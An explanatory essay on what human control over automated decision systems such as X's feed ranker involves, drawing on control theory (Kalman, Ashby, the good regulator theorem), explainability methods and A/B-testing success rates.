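# What counts as human control over an automated decision system

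## The systems, the people around them and six parts of control

An automated decision system is software that selects, ranks, scores or acts on cases without a person deciding each one. Examples include a bank's credit screener, the program that orders the posts in a social media feed, and AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer with little step-by-step instruction. People build these systems, own them and can in principle turn them off, which seems like control. A firm that runs a feed may be able to do all this and still be unable to say why a particular post reached a particular person, or how next month's update will affect the people who read it. Whether anyone controls the feed depends on what a person must be able to do to count as controlling it.

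The answer bears on where power goes as firms automate. If the owners of these systems cannot control them, power may be passing from people to the systems, gradually and without a dramatic takeover. This worry underlies Kulveit and colleagues' (2025) argument about gradual disempowerment. If the owners can control them, automation may instead be moving power from some people to others because, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) argue in *Agentic AI*, a platform that picks the metric for its recommender is making a political choice.

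### How a feed ranker works

A ranking system is an automated decision system that orders items, such as posts or products, for each user. The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published parts of its ranking code in several releases since March 2023. Details have changed between releases, but the order of the steps has stayed much the same. X (2026) describes these steps in the notes to its May 2026 code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started with the finished feed in the 2025 version and traced each decision back to whatever produced it.

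When a user opens the "For You" feed, software gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 in the version that Bekavac and Mayer studied. Some come from accounts the user follows. A model picks the rest by turning the user's history and each available post into lists of numbers and choosing the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The software then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts that are too old, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

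For each remaining post, a second model estimates how likely the user is to react in each of fifteen ways that X lists. These include liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering, as well as negative reactions such as muting the author or reporting the post. The model bases its predictions largely on the user's past reactions.

Fifteen probabilities do not give an order, so the software combines them into a single score:

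score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

In an invented example, a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply then scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, with the less likely reply contributing as much as the like. Reports, blocks and mutes have negative weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that predicting a reaction differs in kind from weighting it. The prediction is a forecast that can be accurate or inaccurate, while the weight is the platform's judgment of what the reaction is worth, which data cannot make correct.

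The software then adjusts the scores. Bekavac and Mayer traced one case through the 2025 code, a reply by an author with a paid verification badge, scored for a reader who does not follow that author. The software multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. Those are the default values in the published code, and X can override them in production. The software also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. Then it sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, runs a final check for things like spam and gore, and inserts advertisements.

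While the user scrolls, the platform logs what happens. These records have two uses that are easy to confuse. They go into the model as input at the next request, so a like this morning can change the feed this afternoon even though the model has not changed. Engineers also use the accumulated logs of many users to train the next version of the model. Gamba and colleagues recount that YouTube described a ranker of this sort in 2016, with a retrieval stage and a ranking stage that its engineers trained on what people watched. Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the logs record reactions to posts that an earlier version selected and contain little information about posts that nobody saw.

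### Who touches what

Four kinds of people come into contact with the ranker, and they touch quite different parts of it.

The owner is the firm, and in practice the executives who speak for it. They decide what the ranker is for, which commercial results it has to deliver and how much anyone else may know about it. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that in August 2026 X published more of its ranking code, along with the parameters that weigh different signals, but withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said that bad actors would use the information to get around those rules.

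Engineers write the code, train the models and set the parameters. Much of their power comes from setting the parameters. Bekavac and Mayer describe X's "feature switches", named values that have only a default in the published code. Engineers set the real values while the system runs, and can give different values to different groups of users in an experiment. An engineer can therefore change what people see without rewriting the ranking code.

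A human reviewer handles individual cases, usually after a complaint or an automatic flag. Depending on the platform's rules, the reviewer might remove a post, restore it, or attach a label that limits how widely it is shown. These decisions don't change the model or the weights, so the next similar post is scored the same way.

Users supply the reactions that the rest of the system runs on, and they have a few controls that vary a lot in strength. When a user blocks an account, the software removes that account's posts before scoring. Tapping "not interested" only adds evidence to the user's history, which may not change the model's predictions in the way the user intended. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a commentary on the 2023 release, noted that predicted negative feedback had a high weight in the formula, so users could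 improve their feeds by spending some time giving such feedback, but it said that more explicit controls would be far better. Users also see only their own feeds, and *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) argued that neither individuals nor society can find out what personalized services show to everyone else.

### What it means to be in control

A person controls something when they can set a goal for it and reliably achieve that goal. This follows the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which adds two conditions. The goal must be attainable, so someone who sets out to win the lottery without cheating and happens to win did not control the draw. The goal must also be something that would not happen anyway, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise.

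Chin and colleagues set no numerical threshold for reliability, leaving it to the context and to whoever sets the goal. That seems right for a definition, though it means two people can agree on every fact about a feed and still disagree about whether its owner controls it. An executive who wants time spent on the app to rise over the year may count a few bad weeks as noise, but a parent who wants a child never to see a certain kind of video will not accept one failure in a hundred.

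On this account, control also depends on who is exercising it and at what level. X's management might reliably get more replies per user while having no idea how to get fewer angry ones. It would then control the feed at the level of total activity but not tone. A user who mutes a word controls whether posts containing it appear, but not what the ranker promotes in their place.

The subject here is narrower in one respect than that of Chin and colleagues. They care about whether people get what they want from the world, and on their view people can do that without controlling any AI system. Someone who is sick of political posts can delete the app and be fully in control of their evenings, but they have not controlled the ranker. When the question is whether people control an automated decision system, the goals that matter are goals about what the system does and what it brings about.

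### The six components

Setting a goal and achieving it require several abilities, and people can have some of them without the others. Chin and colleagues describe achieving a goal as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. For an automated decision system, it helps to divide control somewhat more finely, into six components.

| Component | What the person can do | An everyday instance on a feed ranker |
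|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain how the system arrives at its outputs | An engineer traces a post's high rank to a high predicted chance of a reply |
| Predicting effects | Say in advance what a change will bring about | A team forecasts, before launch, what a larger weight on replies will do to the time people spend in the app |
| Choosing the objective | Decide which quantity the system is built or trained to increase | An executive replaces clicks with watch time |
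| Intervening | Change what the system does while it is running | A reviewer removes a post that the ranker was about to spread |
| Reversing | Return the system to an earlier state and undo what it did in the meantime | An engineer restores last week's model after a bad launch |
| Switching off | Stop the system and carry on without it | The platform shows posts newest first, with no predictions |

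Understanding a system and predicting its effects are different abilities. An engineer can know the scoring formula and still have no idea what a new weight will do once millions of people start reacting to a different feed. Conversely, someone who has watched many launches may forecast the next one quite well with only a rough idea of how the model works. Understanding also comes in degrees. Bekavac and Mayer could establish that X's ranking model uses an author's verification status, but they could not tell whether it raises or lowers a post's score.

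An intervention can be very effective without changing the objective. If a reviewer takes down a cruel post, the ranker keeps rewarding whatever made cruel posts score well. Changing the objective affects how the ranker treats every post, including those no reviewer would have looked at. YouTube changed its objective around 2011–2012, from click-through rate to watch time and session length.

Of the two requirements in the table's entry for reversing, restoring the old model is much easier than undoing the effects of the change. Restoring the model repairs future feeds, but it doesn't change what people have already read or remove their reactions from the logs, where they may be used to train the next version.

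Switching off an automated system depends on having an alternative to switch to. The EU's Digital Services Act, as Bekavac and Mayer summarize it, requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. A user who picks that option turns off personalized ranking for themselves, but only the owner can turn it off for everyone.

Someone who has only some of the six parts has partial control. Most of the people around a ranker are in this position, and philosophers disagree about how much a person must have before partial control counts as control.

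### Influence, responsibility and oversight

Three other relations are easy to mistake for control.

Influence means making some difference to what happens. Every user influences the ranker, because every reaction goes into the record. Outside programmers can also influence it by suggesting changes to X's published code, though X's engineers review the suggestions, as ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported. To have control, a person must also be able to choose a result and reliably bring it about.

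Some theorists doubt that anyone can control a social system. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" such a system, never command it, and who recommend "attunement" instead of control. Chin and colleagues answer that watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions until it tends toward the desired outcome is much of what they mean by control, so the disagreement is largely about framing. Their answer is persuasive up to a point, but it depends entirely on being able to produce that outcome "reliably". An owner who can nudge a feed but cannot tell where it will settle influences the feed without controlling it.

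Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and it names recommender design as a factor in those risks. The company has this duty whether or not anyone inside it can predict what the ranker will do. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly over the design of its paid badge, though none of the three breaches concerned ranking. It fined the company and not the people who designed the badge. So a person can change a system without having to answer to the regulator, while a company can be held responsible for effects it had no means of foreseeing.

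Oversight means watching a system, with or without the power to act on what one sees. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, trace the confusion between oversight and control to the literature on company boards, where some definitions treat the two as the same thing. They take a definition of control from that literature: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". The audit by Bekavac and Mayer was oversight without that capacity. They could not change anything in X's feed, and they could not fully inspect it either, because at 13 points the running code depends on something missing from the release. One missing item was the set of ranking weights in actual use, although X published ranking weights in August 2026. X's new page for checking visibility labels also gives oversight without control. It lets some users learn that a label may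 be limiting their reach, but learning this does not remove the label.

Being part of the process does not guarantee control either, because a person can review every decision without changing any. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a human approves a decision the software has already computed, and nobody designed the system to take that human's judgment into account.

Manheim and Homewood also use timing to separate control from oversight. In their account, control happens before or during operation, while review and repair afterwards count as oversight. The ability to act is a better test than timing, which would put much of reversing outside control. That seems a mistake for a system that runs continuously and that engineers can restore to an earlier version during operation.

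Their other difficulty is harder to resolve. They show that one can describe a factory line with a human quality inspector either as a machine plus someone overseeing it or as a single system that includes a human. A feed with a moderation team can be described in the same two ways. If the reviewers are part of the system, removing a post is one of the ways the firm controls its feed, but if the system is only the ranker, the reviewers are correcting the results of a process they do not steer.

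## What control theory requires: levers, measurements and enough responses

Control engineers face the same difficulty in deciding where a system ends, and they handle it by choosing a boundary and working from there. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a founding text on control in machines and living things, W. Ross Ashby (1956) remarks that people can often draw the boundary of a large system in several equally good places, but that they can't say anything definite until they have drawn it.

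Suppose the system is a feed, made up of the ranking software, the posts and the users. The owner and staff are outside the system. They have levers, which are settings they can change, and measurements, which are numbers they can read. Anything else that changes the system, such as an election or a spam campaign, is a disturbance. Whether the owner can control the feed is then partly a mathematical question, with exact answers for simple models.

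### Feedback and feedforward

A controller that uses feedback corrects an error after it appears. In Ashby's example of a water bath with a thermostat, the heater doesn't respond to a cold flask lowered into the bath until the water has started to cool. A controller that uses feedforward responds to the cause before the error appears, as a mouse does when it runs for its hole because a cat is approaching. On a feed, a team uses feedback when it lowers the scores of new accounts after seeing an increase in spam reports. It uses feedforward when it lowers those scores a week before an election because it expects spam.

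Many animals use both feedback and feedforward. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow, whose brain raises heat production if the blood gets too cool, which is feedback. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold, which is feedforward. Conant and Ashby call feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior". It responds only to errors, so it can never remove all the variation, whereas feedforward in principle could.

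That seems to undervalue feedback. Feedforward works only on causes that someone has thought to watch for and knows how to counter. Feedback also handles causes nobody foresaw, as long as their effects show up in the measurements, and much of the trouble on a large platform probably comes from such causes.

Ashby pointed out another weakness of feedback, which is that it gets less information the better it works. If a team keeps spam reports close to zero, it can no longer learn much from them about how hard spammers are trying. The team can get around this with a controlled experiment, in which it deliberately changes something and measures the result.

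### What levers can move and measurements can show

The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment fully enough to work out what comes next, given the lever settings. In the simplest useful model, the state x changes from one period to the next like this:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here u is the lever setting and y is the measurement. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, B describes how the lever affects the state, and C describes how the measurement depends on the state.

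The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced two properties that such a model can have in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. The model is controllable if some sequence of lever settings will take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if the measurements over time, together with a record of the settings, are enough to work out the state.

Both properties have a simple test. A push on the lever moves the state in the direction B. One period later the effect of that push is AB, then A²B, and so on. If the state contains n numbers, directions after the first n add nothing. So the model is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning its columns point in n independent directions. Similarly, the current measurement gives Cx, and the next gives CAx plus the known effect of the lever. The model is observable exactly when C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked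 on top of each other, have rank n.

An invented example shows how the two properties can come apart. Let the state be engagement and trust, each expressed as a distance above or below its usual level, and let a period be a week:

engagement next week = 0.9 × engagement + push

trust next week = 0.95 × trust − 0.1 × engagement

Left alone, engagement and trust both drift back to normal, but high engagement lowers trust, perhaps because people regret the time they spent. The owner can push and measure engagement. In matrix form, A = [[0.9, 0], [−0.1, 0.95]], B = [1, 0] (written as a column) and C = [1, 0].

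Multiplying out, AB = [0.9, −0.1]. This points in a different direction from B, so the rank is 2 and the lever reaches both engagement and trust. But CA = [0.9, 0], which is only a multiple of C, so the rank of the stacked measurements is 1 and they never show trust. The owner can move something that the owner cannot see. Small changes to the model give different results:

| Version of the model | Rank of [B, AB] | Rank of [C; CA] | What the owner can do |
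|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 1 | Move trust without seeing it |
| Engagement has no effect on trust (−0.1 becomes 0) | 1 | 1 | Neither move trust nor see it |
| The owner surveys trust and stops measuring engagement | 2 | 2 | Move both and see both |
| Low trust slightly reduces engagement (the top-right 0 becomes 0.02) | 2 | 2 | Move both, and infer trust from engagement |

A survey of trust alone is also enough to infer engagement, because this week's engagement affects next week's trust. The version with 0.02 shows a weakness in the rank test. The test is pass or fail, so a very weak connection passes as easily as a strong one, even though noise in real data might well hide the weak one.

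Controllability also doesn't guarantee that the owner can keep the system in a state it has reached. The owner can raise trust by one unit and return engagement to its usual level by pushing by −10 in the first week and +9 in the second, but trust starts to drift back the week after. To hold trust one unit above normal, the owner has to keep engagement half a unit below normal permanently, and no setting of this lever keeps both above normal.

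Because the dashboard doesn't measure trust, two platforms that start with the same engagement and get the same pushes will have identical dashboards forever, even if one starts with trust five units lower. An owner who knows the equations can estimate trust, and any error in the starting guess halves about every fourteen weeks, but only if the equations are right and no scandal hits in the meantime.

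Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. In the example, an analyst with years of records would find that next week's engagement is 0.9 times this week's plus the push. The analyst's forecasts would be perfect, but the records would contain no sign that trust existed.

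### Enough responses

Even a lever that reaches everything may not be enough if the system meets many different disturbances. Ashby described the problem as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet gives the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

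Suppose a table has a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator who wants the same outcome every time then has to use a different response for each disturbance, so c responses can produce that outcome for at most c disturbances. With r disturbances, there are therefore at least r/c different outcomes. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. Under the same assumption, a platform that meets 1,000 kinds of disturbance with 10 responses will have at least 100 different outcomes, whichever responses its staff choose.

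The law follows from counting, so no new technology can overturn it, but its condition often fails. If the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum drops to r/(kc). Deleting a post has much the same result for many kinds of spam, so k is large and one response may be enough. Showing that a platform has more kinds of posts than kinds of responses therefore proves little unless one also shows that the same response leads to different results on different posts. The law also counts outcomes without regard to whether they are acceptable, so a system could have a hundred acceptable outcomes or only one that is terrible.

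Ashby wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted in terms of regulation to the capacity of one man, though he added that the future would have to test this claim. An executive at a platform has the same limit, because one person can take in and send out only so much information in a day, so any further responses have to come from somewhere else.

Rules are the easiest way to supply responses. A rule such as "remove posts that sell prescription drugs" settles every case it covers without a new decision, and it works when the cases have something in common. Ashby calls such regularities constraints, and he thinks finding them is the only hope for a regulator that cannot increase its capacity or lower its standards. The drawback is that a rule treats some cases alike, such as a post selling pills and a pharmacist's post about how to recognize fake ones, because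 its author never considered how they differ.

Delegation brings in other people's judgment. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets routes and bonuses so that its drivers deliver on time by pursuing their own goals, without the company steering their every move. The drivers' judgment gives the company a response to every blocked road, but the company then has to manage people whose goals only partly match its own.

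Automation adds far more responses than either. Picking one post out of 1,700 candidates, roughly the number Bekavac and Mayer found for X, takes about 10.7 bits, or nearly eleven yes-or-no choices. A ranker makes that selection for every request just to fill the top place. An executive who picks one of eight possible objectives supplies three bits, once. By this measure, the executive makes a tiny share of the total selection.

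That need not mean the executive has lost control. Ashby compares added selection to a crane, whose engine supplies almost all the power that lifts the load. A crane designer knows this, but the driver can reasonably think of the crane as multiplying their own strength. The comparison holds only as long as the load follows the handle. But automation gives the owner a second system to control, and the owner has to know how that system responds.

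Responses also count only if somebody will use them. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. A powerful heater may fail in a blizzard, just as a small one would, if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, a platform's engineers may be able to slow resharing across a whole country, but that response does not help if executives would never approve it. Responses must also come in time, so a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater is.

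### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", proves a narrower result than its title suggests. People still cite it for the broader claim that every successful controller must contain a model of what it controls, which can seem to follow if an owner has to know how a system responds.

They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two lead to different outcomes. Then one could make the outcomes more concentrated by shifting some probability from one response to the other, so the regulator was not optimal after all. All the responses an optimal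 regulator gives in one state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can keep any one of them and drop the rest, leaving exactly one response for each state.

Conant and Ashby call that regulator a model because its response is a function of the system's state. By this definition, a lookup table is a model, and so is a regulator that gives the same response in every state, if that response is the best one. The proof doesn't require the regulator to forecast anything, and the outcomes have to be uniform but not necessarily good. Conant and Ashby also admit that regulators that are not models can do equally well, though they describe these as unnecessarily complex.

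None of this supports the conclusion at the end of their paper that the brain must model its environment. Chin and colleagues also read too much into the theorem when they cite it to show that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment. Anyone running a platform may well need one, but the theorem does not establish this. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, want to use the theorem as a guide to building AI systems with an internal representation of the world. They describe the relation between regulator and system as one-to-one, whereas the proof allows many states to share a single response. They sensibly caution that sudden bursts of change and events unlike past ones strain a close match between regulator and system.

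Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defended the slogan by changing what it means to have a model. They count a regulator as good if there is a set of joint states of the regulator and its environment that are all acceptable and that the pair never leaves once inside. For each state of the regulator, an observer can list the environment states that can accompany it within the set, and treat that list as what the regulator "believes" about its environment. Virgo and colleagues proved that, in systems that move in discrete steps with no randomness, these lists change over time as the beliefs of a careful reasoner would, though one who may sometimes forget things. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator in such systems as having a model.

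The model may be trivial, however. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which keeps a door open and has only one state, so the "belief" an observer attributes to it never changes. A detective, at the other extreme, updates after every clue. Because both count as good regulators, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

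This seems right for feeds as well. A platform can keep predicted outrage out of its ranking by showing posts newest first, without anyone knowing what outrages people. But to make its readers less angry, it would probably have to track something about what makes them angry.

### Where platforms break the assumptions

Kalman's tests assume a linear system, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. A ranker is nonlinear because it sorts posts. Changing a weight may have no effect until the change is large enough to make two posts swap places, and then a user sees something quite different. Engineers can approximate a nonlinear system with a linear one near its present state, but the approximation is a poor guide to a big change, such as a new objective.

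The tests also assume that A and B stay the same while the owner works the lever, but people on a platform respond to the change. If replies start to count for more, some authors will write posts designed to get replies, and the same lever will have a different effect next month. Conant and Ashby's theorem similarly requires the frequencies of the system's states to stay constant or change slowly. Users also have their own aims, and one can use the test from their side to find which posts a user's own clicks could ever bring up.

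Real levers have limits, which the rank of a matrix does not reflect. In the engagement example, one route to higher trust began with a push of −10. If the owner can push by at most 1 each week, trust does not pass one unit until the sixth week, when engagement is 4.7 units below normal. The owner's shareholders may lose patience before then. However long the owner keeps pushing, this lever can never raise trust by more than twenty units.

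Some goals apply to every moment rather than to the state a system reaches. For example, a platform could violate the goal that no child ever sees a certain kind of video many times and still reach an excellent state. Other goals, such as treating two similar authors alike, are about how decisions relate to each other.

So passing the tests is weak evidence about a real platform, though failing them can still be informative. If trust affects none of the owner's measurements, even indirectly, no analysis of those measurements will reveal it, whether or not the system is linear.

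Watson and Brezovec raise the more radical objection that outsiders can only perturb a social system. Chin and colleagues report that the pair draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and on the theory of autopoietic systems, which produce and maintain themselves through their own operations. An outside event can trigger a change in such a system, but the system's own workings determine what that change is. Watson and Brezovec compare politics to a turbulent ecology, prone to sudden shifts, and think public debate is similarly turbulent now that algorithms amplify it.

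However, even the simple linear model has this structure. The lever only adds a push, and A, which belongs to the system, determines the push's later effects. A system that outsiders can only perturb may still be fully controllable, provided its responses are regular enough for the owner to learn.

Chin and colleagues already count this kind of indirect steering as control. They add that without the concept we could not distinguish people who can steer a system from those who can't. This is a good reason to keep the concept, but it doesn't show that any particular platform can be steered. The objection is strongest where users adapt quickly, because the owner's knowledge of how they respond may go out of date as fast as anyone can gather it.

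Ashby gives some reason for hope. He observes that most systems on Earth consist of loosely connected parts; turning a page, for example, does not change the lights in the room. A regulator can deal with such a system one part at a time. Feed ranking may be harder to regulate than most systems, because posts compete for the same few places and moving one up pushes others down.

### Formal control theory for AI models

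The same mathematics may apply to AI models. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that AI safety research relies too much on observations of particular models, which are hard to generalize, and should adopt formal control theory. The paper divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training and behavior to society. Each layer has its own states, measurements and levers, so that researchers can work out how a change in one layer affects the others.

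To show how this might work, Perrier gives a toy model of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and u is the adjustment at each step. The measurement y is a single score for performance or safety, such as toxicity, and c sets how much each weight contributes to it. The aim is to keep y close to a target.

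This model passes Kalman's test for controllability but fails his test for observability. The trainer can adjust every weight, so leaving the noise aside, the system is controllable in one step. But A is the identity matrix, so every measurement captures the same combination of weights, and the observability rank is 1. If the model has a billion weights, the score measures only one dimension out of a billion. A trainer could hold toxicity exactly on target while everything the score doesn't measure drifts.

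In practice, developers can read the weights directly, but they cannot tell from them how the model will behave in situations they have not tried. A more realistic state would therefore include the model's possible behaviors, and nobody has a complete list of those.

Perrier responds to the objection that formal methods are infeasible for systems this complicated. The paper proposes stochastic control, which models uncertainty explicitly and aims for bounds that hold with high probability rather than absolute guarantees. This makes the task more manageable, but the reliability of a probability bound depends on how accurately the uncertainty is described. The toy model assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution and that the trainer already knows how each weight affects the score.

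## Understanding the system and predicting its effects

Nobody understands a large feed ranker as well as Perrier's trainer understands the toy model, though the people around it each know something about it. Suppose a teenager's feed keeps showing her videos about dieting. Someone could ask what the platform trained the ranker to do, why it showed her a particular video, how often it shows such videos to teenagers, and whether watching them harms her. A person who can answer one of these questions may be unable to answer the others.

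### Four things to understand

Code and documentation show how engineers built a system and what they trained it to do. A person can use them to check whether a rule exists, find the setting that needs changing, or replace one objective with another. They explain a lot about a simple system. Amazon's early recommender suggested products that people with similar purchases had bought, and Gamba and colleagues note that the people it affected could more or less follow this logic. A modern ranker's code explains much less, because the model learned its weights from data. Even the parts that people wrote are hard to document. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) reports that a mature system's configuration can have far more lines than its code, and that engineers may have to remember that one input was wrong for a few days in September.

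To explain a single decision, engineers often use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. For example, a hypothetical model predicts a 2% chance of a reply to an ordinary post. The prediction is 4% if the only added input is that the author is a friend, 3% if it is that the post asks a question, and 9% with both. One common method, the Shapley value, averages what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added. Friendship adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4. The question adds 1 or 5, so its share is 3. Together they account for the whole rise from 2% to 9%. Removing friendship would lower the prediction by 6 points, not 4, because the two inputs reinforce each other, so it is easy to misread an input's share as the effect of removing it.

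A contrastive explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher salary would have been enough. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) shows that such advice can fail because changing one input may change others, and correcting those may change still more. The advice can also call for a larger change than necessary. Someone who changes jobs will probably get a new salary without extra effort, so a smaller step might be enough. If many people follow the advice, the model's data also change, and *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes taking this into account when choosing the model. Explanations of single decisions are useful for appeals and for finding bugs, but they are a poor basis for forecasts.

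An explanation of an automated decision may miss the cause entirely. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) tested two models that reorder lists of candidates, giving them the same 20 items in different orders. The order alone changed whether the right item made the top ten in 26.8% of cases for one model and 34.9% for the other. An explanation that mentioned only the user and the item would have left out the effect of the order.

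To learn how a system behaves in general, an auditor runs it on many cases and looks for patterns, such as worse treatment of one group. Engineers also use ablation, in which they remove an input or a component and measure how much worse the system performs. Sculley and colleagues recommended doing this regularly for every input, to find the ones a model doesn't need. Ablation can mislead when two inputs carry the same information, because removing either one alone doesn't hurt performance, even though removing both might hurt it a lot.

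The reliability of audits and ablation depends on the test cases. *Decision4Rec* (2026) describes a mistake its researchers made while preparing training records. The model was given a list of candidates and had to pick the item a user had chosen. When an earlier stage had left that item out, the researchers added it to the list. A model could then score well by picking the item that looked unlike the others, which would be useless with real users.

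An audit can show that a ranker gives teenagers many dieting videos, but not that the videos hurt them. To support a claim that a change made people better or worse off, researchers need an outcome study, which compares what happens to people who get different feeds, ideally assigned at random. Outsiders can rarely run such a study. Bodo and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that companies such as Nielsen had long measured what people watched on television, but that nothing similar existed for personalized media.

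### Why a small change has distant effects

Engineers who know their own part of a ranker well may still be surprised by what happens when they change it. Sculley and colleagues summed up the reason as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

A small invented model shows how this works. It predicts how much a user will engage with an author's posts:

prediction = 2 × past replies + 1 × past profile visits

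Both inputs are measured as differences from their averages. People who reply to an author also tend to visit the author's profile, so in the logs visits rise by 0.8, on average, for each extra reply. Suppose an engineer removes visits from the model and retrains it. The weight on replies rises from 2 to 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 without anyone editing it directly, because replies now account for part of what visits used to explain. Authors the user replies to without visiting their profiles then score higher, and authors whose profiles the user visits without replying score lower.

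Effects also spread between models. Sculley and colleagues described models that use another model's output without that model's engineers knowing. If the output is always too high for certain posts, the model using it learns to allow for the error, and correcting the original model then makes the other one worse. Two systems can also affect each other without exchanging data. If one picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving either one changes which products and reviews people click on.

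The slogan is too strong if taken literally, because many changes have effects too small to matter. But the parts of a ranker have become more tightly connected since 2015. The lower layers of the prediction model now typically build a shared description of the user and the post, and a separate small "head" on top uses it to make each prediction. *Lightweight Ranking Heads* (Girija, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences at YouTube. Training a new head normally alters the shared layers, which can make the older predictions worse. The models that combine the predictions must also be trained to use the new one, which can take weeks of fresh data. A platform may have hundreds of experimental models running at once, and updating them can delay a launch by months.

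YouTube's engineers found a way to limit some of this. They let a new head use the shared layers but prevent its training from altering them, so the older predictions don't change. A round of experiments now takes days instead of several weeks, but the isolated heads are somewhat less accurate. When predicting clicks, an isolated head ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one 77.2% of the time, compared with 78.1% for an ordinary head.

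The isolation works in only one direction, because changes to the shared layers still affect the new head. Once the new prediction counts toward the final score, it can also change what users see. The engineers have made effects inside the model easier to predict, but not effects on people.

### How often ideas work

Technology companies routinely test changes on randomly assigned users before launching them, so their records give some idea of how well people foresee the effects of their own work. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected these success rates:

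| Company or source | Ideas that succeeded | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 2009 |
| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 20% | 2006 |
| Bing | 15% | 2014 |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 2007–2020 |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 2022 |

An experiment counted as a success if the company believed it had produced a true improvement in the "overall evaluation criterion", the measure the company uses to judge experiments. Kohavi and colleagues call the figures ballpark estimates, partly because companies may count differently.

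Spotify's more recent figures are similar. Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, from 2025, gives a win rate of about 12% for the two divisions that run about 80% of its experiments. A win required a significant gain on at least one success metric and no sign of decline on any other metric. Spotify's *What is a Win Rate?*, updated in July 2026, still gives 12%, but its definition requires only a gain on the primary success metric. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, reports that the company withdraws 42% of the changes it tests. The post is inconsistent about whether the 42% includes changes that failed to help or only those that made something worse. It also promotes a testing platform that Spotify sells.

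Success rates don't measure forecasting skill directly. A team may correctly give an idea a one-in-ten chance of success and test it anyway because a win would be worth a lot. Some of Spotify's experiments involve infrastructure that nobody expected users to enjoy. Many failed changes also had no effect. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, which analyzed 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. *Valuing Winners* (2026) used 82% to match data from the testing company Optimizely. Harm may be more common on a mature product. Effects at Netflix center roughly on zero, according to *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), but Spotify's lean negative.

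The selection of experiments also matters. The new version won 43% of the 318 past website tests in *Squoosh Bench* (2026). In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) analyzed a design agency's library, where the new version won 76% of the tests with a recorded winner. Agencies like to display their successes, so neither figure is strong evidence of how often new ideas work.

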